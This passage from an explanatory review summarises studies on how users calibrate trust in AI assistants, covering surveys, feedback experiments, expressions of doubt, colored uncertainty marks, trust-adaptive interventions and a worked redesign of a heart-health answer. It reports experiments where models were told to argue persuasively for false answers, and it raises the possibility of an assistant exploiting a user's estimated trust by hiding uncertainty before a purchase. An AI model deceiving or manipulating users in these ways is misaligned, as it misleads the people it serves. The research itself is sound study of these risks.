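| Easier and more convenient | 3.54 | 2.38 |
| More human-like and personal | 3.52 | 2.72 |
| Conversational | 3.48 | 2.68 |

Across all 173 people, the average for "more human-like and personal" works out at about 3.2, just above the neutral midpoint of 3. Daily users of both services agreed with it more than the less frequent ChatGPT users did, but they were almost equally willing to accept errors for all three reasons, including convenience. The less frequent users rejected accepting errors for convenience more firmly than for the other two reasons.

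The wording makes it hard to tell how much accuracy anyone would give up. "Human-like and personal" combines two qualities, and a person might care about a friendly tone but not personalization. Every source is sometimes wrong, and the statement did not say that ChatGPT was wrong more often than Google, so someone could agree just because they preferred ChatGPT. A clearer question would have given an error rate for each service and asked which one people would choose.

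Agreement also does not imply excess trust, because a person may know roughly how often the answers are wrong and accept that in return for a better conversation. Yazan and colleagues suggest that daily users of both services may get ideas from ChatGPT and check them on Google, in which case they would end up losing little accuracy.

Other answers in the survey give more reason for concern. People who used both ChatGPT and Google daily rated ChatGPT's trustworthiness at 4.30 out of 5, slightly higher than Google's, and 58% trusted ChatGPT more. In the other group, 83% trusted Google more. Both groups most often named personalized responses as their reason for preferring ChatGPT. The survey doesn't show whether personalization led people to trust ChatGPT or whether people who already trusted it came to value its personalized answers, and the researchers draw no conclusion about which came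 first.

### What users know about memory

Users can suspect that an answer relies on an outdated memory only if they know the assistant may be using one. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* reports interviews with 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, about ChatGPT's memory. Some believed it lasted only for a single conversation. Others thought their chats became part of the model's training data, and several said they did not know how memory worked. One interviewee, an AI researcher, had never used the feature.

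These mistaken ideas could affect how people judge an answer. Someone who thinks each new chat starts from nothing has no reason to ask whether a wrong recommendation came from something she said last month. She may also start a new chat hoping to remove a mistaken memory, which ChatGPT will retrieve again.

Participants noticed some errors. One said that ChatGPT kept changing a program to fit his first request after he had moved on, until he started again in a new environment. Another asked about combustion and later found the subject appearing in unrelated coursework. The first problem may have come from a single long conversation rather than saved memory. The researchers acknowledge that participants often confused the two.

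Several participants wanted to know which memories had shaped an answer. One pointed out that ChatGPT showed a notice when it updated a memory but not when it used one. Another wanted to see what the system had inferred about him and how confident it was, which would separate inferences from recorded facts. The sample of eighteen young, mostly well-educated people is too small and narrow to show how common these views are, and memory features have changed since the interviews. The interviews do show that even people who use several chatbots can misunderstand what an answer is based on.

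### How people respond to errors

Learning that chatbots make things up lowers some people's trust in them but not others'. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland or Austria, about hallucinations (plausible but false statements). Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had encountered one. Asked about the effect on their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight fall and 31% a large one.

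Trust can reasonably stay the same after someone sees a wrong answer, because a person who already expected one answer in ten to be wrong learns little from seeing one. Some of the large drops in trust came from people who had not known that hallucinations existed until they saw an example in the survey, so the survey itself caused part of the drop it measured.

About a tenth of participants said their trust depended on the stakes. One participant would trust an answer completely if a mistake did not matter, but only 70% to 80% if the answer had to be right. This is a reasonable way to decide when to check an answer, but it makes no sense as an estimate of accuracy, because the stakes do not affect how likely the answer is to be correct.

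In the same survey, 38% said they always verified what a model told them, 51% said they sometimes did and 11% said they never did. People may check less often than they say. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people clicked a link in only about a quarter of the replies that had one, although clicking a link is not the only way to check. Ryser and colleagues found participants who claimed to verify everything but admitted to accepting summaries without question.

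Summaries are the part of this survey closest to answers drawn from a user's own data, because the user supplies the text. After seeing the example of a hallucination, one participant worried about the many texts they had already asked a model to summarize. Another felt fairly safe asking a model to shorten passages they had written themselves, and used only the parts that seemed right. Someone who asks for a summary to avoid reading a long document can't check it against their own knowledge of the text, as the writer of a passage can.

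## Tests of feedback and interface signals that adjust trust

Experiments suggest that people learn how far to trust an assistant by using it, but only if they get feedback on which answers were wrong. Designers have also tried adding signals to the answers themselves, such as expressions of doubt, colored warnings and opposing arguments. Several of these signals led people to accept fewer wrong answers, mostly in tasks where a reliable check was readily available.

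### Learning from an assistant's record

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on how an assistant's record affects people's reliance on it. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, half of them about physics, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI model, and answered those five again.

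The model had instructions to argue for a particular answer, true or false. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Only some participants saw the right answer after each conversation.

The table shows how many participants adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation, in three of the experiments.

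| Fifth question | Saw the right answers | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the participant had answered correctly and confidently | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| One the participant had answered correctly and confidently | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

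The top two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students. The bottom two come from a single experiment in which the researchers assigned feedback at random, and they cover the 203 students who had full conversations.

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The difference between 48% and 38% in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. With feedback, people followed the bad assistant much less, although 61% still did so when they were unsure of their own answer.

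A good record can also lead people to accept a wrong answer. In the experiment that produced the 67% figure, the assistant's fifth answer was always wrong, so two-thirds of the people who had seen it succeed four times gave up a correct answer. They had learned from the feedback how often the assistant was right, but not how to recognize when it was wrong. Switching was still a reasonable bet, because the assistant had been right four times out of four, while participants had been wrong on 45% of the initial questions they answered with at least 90% confidence.

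Participants relied heavily on the AI at first, so feedback mostly lowered their reliance. In the fourth experiment, which recruited adults online and always gave feedback, participants who disagreed with an AI adviser in the first conversation adopted its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. By the fifth conversation, participants followed the AI 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right in half the conversations.

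Participants sometimes noticed that an assistant was unreliable and followed it anyway. In the experiment with unsure students and no feedback, students with the always-wrong assistant rated how often it made mistakes at 4.0 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for the always-right one, but were just as likely to adopt its answer. The instructions had warned everyone that the assistant might be wrong and told them to think critically. Because there was no group without this warning, the experiments cannot show how much it helped, but it did not stop participants from following an unreliable assistant.

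These rates are probably higher than an ordinary assistant would produce, because the researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. When the assistant stated its answer without a conversation, 17% of students adopted it in the fifth round, compared with 42% of those who could discuss it. Participants also used the assistant for only one session, while a real user might have months to discover a pattern.

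### Mistakes that users never discover

Users of a personal assistant get feedback on some answers much more often than on others. A man who asks for his license plate number can check it against the car. The woman with the broadband contract learns of the assistant's mistake only when the provider charges her a fee, four months after her question, and she may blame the provider instead. A user who receives a grade for heart health may never learn whether it was right.

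This uneven feedback could make people overconfident in inferences even if they learn perfectly from what they see. The invented assistant from earlier gives 80 recorded facts, 95% of them right, and 20 inferences, half of them right. Suppose a user eventually learns the truth about half of the recorded facts and a tenth of the inferences.

| Type of statement | Given | Truth discovered | Right among those discovered |
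|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded facts | 80 | 40 | 38 |
| Inferences | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 42 | 39 |

In her experience, the assistant has been right 39 times out of 42, or 93%. If she applies that figure to the next inference, she overestimates its chance of being right by 43 points. To avoid this, she would need separate records for the two types of statement, but she could learn little about the accuracy of inferences from two discovered ones.

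When there is no feedback, a user's own knowledge offers some protection against wrong answers. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and estimated that an AI arguing for a wrong answer would persuade 82% of people who had given the right answer with 50% confidence, but 60% of those who had given it with 90% confidence. So a user who is sure of her daughter's age should be better at resisting a false statement about it than one about a contract she has half forgotten.

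Rejecting one false statement may not make a user more careful with the next. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who received no feedback and disagreed with the assistant during the first four conversations accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. They could often tell the difference, yet those whose assistant was always wrong relied on it no less in the fifth conversation. The researchers suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

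### Expressing doubt in words

An assistant can instead warn users about a particular answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested two ways of wording such a warning with 404 people in the United States, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups could read replies from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The replies were right on four questions and wrong on four. All four groups could search the internet.

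The first group saw the replies with no expressions of doubt. In the second group, half of the replies began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In the third, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The fourth group had no AI.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
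| No doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person doubt in half the replies | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal doubt in half the replies | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | Not asked |

First-person doubt significantly reduced agreement and increased accuracy. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects in the same direction, which were not significant.

The figures also give a rough idea of whether people rejected right answers as well as wrong ones. Let R be the rate of agreement with right answers and W the rate of agreement with wrong ones. Because the AI was right half the time, agreement is (R + W) / 2 and accuracy is (R + 1 − W) / 2, so:

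R = agreement + accuracy − 0.5

W = agreement − accuracy + 0.5

Without any expression of doubt, people accepted about 95% of right answers (R) and about 67% of wrong ones (W). With first-person doubt, they accepted about 98% of right answers and about 52% of wrong ones. These figures are approximate because the published percentages are estimates from a statistical model, not simple counts. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also attributed the gain in accuracy to less reliance on wrong answers.

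This result is surprising because the researchers chose at random which replies would express doubt, so the doubt didn't indicate whether an answer was right. It probably helped by sending people to other sources. In the group with first-person doubt, participants said they had used their own internet search for 34.1% of the replies that expressed doubt and 23.0% of those that didn't. Almost everyone in the group without the AI searched, and that group did best. The AI was wrong half the time, and the doubt mostly undid the harm of consulting it.

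The same wording may be less effective for answers drawn from personal records. A user can correct a claim about a disease by searching the internet, but to find out when her broadband contract ends, she would have to search her mailbox or call the provider. She may have asked the assistant so that she could avoid that work.

First-person expressions of doubt also made people less willing to use the system, although they did not significantly change how trustworthy people thought it was. One participant complained that the system was "very non-committal". A company may therefore hesitate to adopt wording that makes its users more accurate but less willing to use its product.

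Strong expressions of doubt can lead people to discard an answer almost completely. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases.

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
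| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore mean little, but the gap between phrases expressing doubt and those expressing certainty is too large to be due to chance. "Not completely sure" could describe an answer with an 80% chance of being right, but nobody relied on answers worded that way. If an assistant used that phrase for every health reading with some measurement error, users might ignore correct warnings.

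Wording improves calibration only if it expresses doubt more often for wrong answers than for right ones. Steyvers and colleagues improved calibration by matching the tone of explanations to the model's confidence. If doubt appeared at random, a user with no other source would reject some right answers along with the wrong ones.

### Coloring doubtful numbers

Color can direct users to a specific doubtful detail. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 120 people to choose between pairs of cars using AI search based on GPT-3. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a right answer. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), dates the experiments to 2023.

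The system colored measurements according to the probability GPT-3 assigned to each one as it wrote it. One group saw measurements with a probability of 50% or less in red. A second group also saw all other measurements in green, and a third saw plain text. The first two car comparisons were easy for the model. On the third, it tended to give a large car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down, which made the car look cramped.

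On the difficult comparison, 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red marks alone and 58% of those who saw red and green marks. All three groups did about equally well on the easy comparisons.

The colored text worked by prompting people to search again. Among people whose first search asked for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with colored text searched again on the difficult task, compared with 2 of 19 with plain text. On the easy task just before it, 5 of 24 with colored text and 2 of 19 with plain text did so. People with colored text therefore did most of their extra checking on the difficult task, where the answer was wrong.

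The experiment gave this method two advantages that it might not have in a real product. First, the researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every search except the first one on the difficult task, so anyone who searched again was likely to find the correct measurement. Second, they made the red marks appear mainly on wrong numbers. The results therefore show that people can use an accurate warning, but not how often they would reject a correct number because it was marked red.

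In the broadband example, the color would probably have been green because nothing the model had read suggested another date, and its probabilities cannot reflect an email that the search missed. Repeating the search might return the same email again. Coloring seems more useful when the model has misread a record or found two records that conflict.

The colored marks led to an extra search and some extra time. Average ratings of the search experience were 4.2 out of 5 with plain text, 3.9 with red marks and 3.7 with both colors, though these differences could be due to chance. Ratings of reliability did not differ significantly either, so a survey would have missed the main effect. In a related experiment with 90 people, those using AI search chose correctly on a difficult comparison 47% of the time, compared with 93% for those using an ordinary search engine, but the two groups rated their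 results as equally reliable.

### Adapting to the user's trust

A warning could help a user who trusts an assistant too much but harm one who already trusts it too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore tested an assistant that changed its behavior according to how much each user trusted it at that moment.

For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final choice. They then saw the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some participants answered school science questions, while practicing doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. In most of the experiments the AI was a simulation, which let the researchers control its accuracy. The standard version was right 71% of the time.

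Doctors' trust in the AI predicted both accepting its wrong diagnoses and rejecting its right ones. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers tested several responses to these moments:

| User's trust | What the assistant did | Result |
|---|---|---|
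| Below 5 | Gave reasons for its answer | People rejected fewer right answers |
| Below 5 | Showed "AI is thinking" for 10 seconds | No clear benefit |
| Above 8 | Gave reasons why it might be wrong | People accepted fewer wrong answers |
| Above 8 | Made the user wait 10 seconds before deciding | People accepted fewer wrong answers |

Opposing reasons shown at moments of high trust reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23% and the total of both kinds of mistake by 19% to 36%, so they did not simply make people reject everything. Showing the reasons all the time helped less. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse with constant opposing reasons than with none, perhaps because they stopped reading them carefully.

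The approach also worked with a real language model, a small version of Llama 3.1, on the science questions. In cases where the user and the model had initially disagreed, Srinivasan and Thomason found that acceptance of wrong answers fell from 56.4% to 42.4% when trust was high, and rejection of right answers fell from 65.1% to 44.4% when trust was low. Accuracy across these cases rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. Each group had only 30 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

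This method would be hard to use in an ordinary assistant, which has no direct measure of how much the user trusts it. The researchers tried to estimate trust from the model's recent accuracy, its confidence and the results of earlier problems. Their best estimate had a correlation of 0.51 with the trust people reported, and none of the estimates identified moments of very high or very low trust well. The researchers also gave people feedback after every problem, which few products can do.

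High trust can also be warranted. If an assistant reads license plate numbers correctly 99% of the time, a user who rates her trust at 9 out of 10 doesn't need to hear reasons for doubt, but the same rating would be far too high for guesses about her heart. A fixed trust threshold cannot separate these cases, and Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with the assistant's actual ability.

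An assistant with years of personal conversations might estimate a user's trust better than one with only a few quiz results. It could also use that estimate against the user, for example by not disclosing that an answer is uncertain to someone about to buy something. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against such manipulation and recommend telling users that the assistant is tracking their trust. Zhang and colleagues' agent avoided the problem by responding to the risk in a message rather than the user's state. It asked for confirmation only when it detected private information.

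### Personal questions that reduce checking

Some features meant to improve personal answers also make people check them less. Assistants increasingly ask about a user's preferences before recommending something. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how these questions affected 180 people, who each considered three everyday decisions, such as choosing a hotel or a smart lock.

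Each decision came with three firm requirements. Half of the participants answered two questions about their preferences and then received a recommendation that followed their choices. The other half received a recommendation straight away. One of the three recommendations met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. For example, a participant who preferred to install a lock himself might get a plan for doing so that had the lock arriving in two weeks, when he needed it within one. He could find the mistake by comparing the plan with the requirements on the same screen.

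| Measure | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| "The assistant understood which requirements and preferences mattered to me" (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

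The questions raised acceptance of correct and faulty recommendations by about the same amount, so people did not get much better at telling them apart. The gap in acceptance was 22 points without questions and 24 with them. Three ratings of general trust did not change significantly.

Some of the extra acceptance was justified. People who had answered questions asked for fewer changes based on personal taste, which suggests that the recommendations suited them better. But a better match to someone's taste doesn't show that a delivery will arrive in time. Participants who had answered questions accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the fault lay in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it lay elsewhere. They also named the fault less often (23% compared with 37%).

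This is the closest known test of an answer that contains both a correct personal detail and an error. The plan for the lock got the man's preference right but the deadline wrong, much as the broadband answer got the provider right but the date wrong.

The result may not carry over fully to an assistant that reads preferences from a user's records. Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations that their experiment could not separate. Answering a question may make people feel they have settled the matter, or seeing their own preference in the reply may make the reply look well considered. Only the second explanation would apply when an assistant finds the preference in an old email.

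### What current assistants show

A cited passage, as in NotebookLM, can show that a statement matches a record, while ChatGPT's permission request shows only that an answer may draw on health records. ChatGPT's list of a user's conditions and medications lets the user correct a mistake before it affects an answer, but does not show which entries influenced a particular reply.

No known published experiment has tested whether any of these displays improves calibration. The nearest evidence comes from the study of hotel and lock recommendations, in which every paragraph had a badge that opened its sources. Participants opened at least one badge for 46% of recommendations without questions and 37% of those with questions, a difference that was not significant. Opening the badges could not expose the planted mistakes, because the faulty paragraphs reported their sources accurately. For example,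 one paragraph correctly said that a lock took two weeks to arrive, and the mistake was recommending that lock.

Zheng and colleagues propose, but did not test, more informative cues that would show which parts of an answer the assistant had personalized, which requirements it had checked and which conclusions rested on assumptions. They also warn that marking a whole topic as "covered" could make people feel they no longer need to check it.

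### A redesigned heart-health answer

Fowler's question about his heart shows how these signals might fit together. Suppose another man asks the same question in December 2026, and his watch estimated his VO2 max at 35 on 12 November. Studies have found that Apple Watch estimates of VO2 max run 13% low on average, but all the other figures in this example are invented.

The assistant should first correct for the average error:

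35 / (1 − 0.13) ≈ 40.2

The correction does not make the estimate exact, because errors vary from person to person. Suppose that the remaining errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4, and that the assistant calls anyone above 38 fit. If it knows nothing else about the man's fitness, the probability that he is above the line is:

P(true value > 38) = Φ((40.2 − 38) / 4) = Φ(0.55) ≈ 0.71

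Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. He was below the line on the original reading and is above it on the corrected one, but there is still a 29% chance that he falls short. If the standard deviation were 8, that chance would rise to about 39%, and a letter grade would not show any of this uncertainty.

| Part of the answer | Possible wording | Experimental support |
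|---|---|---|
| Record and date | "Your watch estimated your VO2 max at 35 on 12 November 2026." | Partial: sources have helped people reject wrong answers, but not in tests with personal records |
| Measurement error | "Watch estimates run 13% low on average, so a treadmill test might show about 40. Your own result could be several points higher or lower." | Indirect: displays of uncertainty have helped in other tasks |
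| Inference | "You are probably fit for your age. That is my conclusion, and your watch did not measure it." | None known |
| Missing information | "I found no cholesterol test after 2023. Have you had one at another clinic, or changed watches this year?" | None known |
| Confidence | "I'm about 70% sure that you are fit. I can't grade your heart from this data." | Good for wording and color in general, untested for personal data |

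The record and date would help the man notice if the assistant had used an old reading or confused him with someone else. They would not reveal an error in the watch, since the stored value really is 35.

Evidence on showing measurement error comes from other fields. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment on house prices in which a diagram of a system's uncertainty made people slow down and think more analytically. They also note that numbers and diagrams showing uncertainty often confuse people, including experts. A sentence about what a treadmill test might show could be easier to understand than a probability, but nobody appears to have compared the two for health readings.

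When the inference is labeled, the man can see which part he cannot check by opening a record. But if only the conclusions, and not the readings, carry a warning, he may mistake the watch's estimate for a measurement, so the wording in the table includes the word "estimate" and the size of its error.

The list of missing information would help most with mistakes like the one in the broadband example. An assistant that wrote "I found no messages from your provider after March 2025. Have you changed your plan since?" would have reminded the woman of her upgrade. But an assistant can list only the gaps it checks for. The experiment on preference questions also suggests that people may check an answer less after replying to a question about it, though a question about a missing fact may not have the same effect as one about taste.

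The confidence figure also needs testing, because answers that a model marks "70%" confident may not be right 70% of the time. To estimate confidence, Srinivasan and Thomason generated ten answers to each question with Llama 3.1, chose the most common one and used its share of the ten as the confidence figure. They found this figure better calibrated than the one the model gave when asked how confident it was.

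In the earlier invented set of ten grades, no grade appeared more than three times, so this method would give the most common grades only 30% confidence each. That is a good reason not to show a grade at all. Like repeating a question by hand, the method would miss an error that every attempt shared.

Nobody has tested the five parts together, and they may interfere with one another. The redesigned answer is much longer than a letter grade, and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raise belief even when they add no useful information. Too much expressed doubt could also lead a man with a real heart problem to dismiss a correct warning. If the answer starts by refusing to give a grade, a user who reads only the first line will at least not leave with an F or a B.
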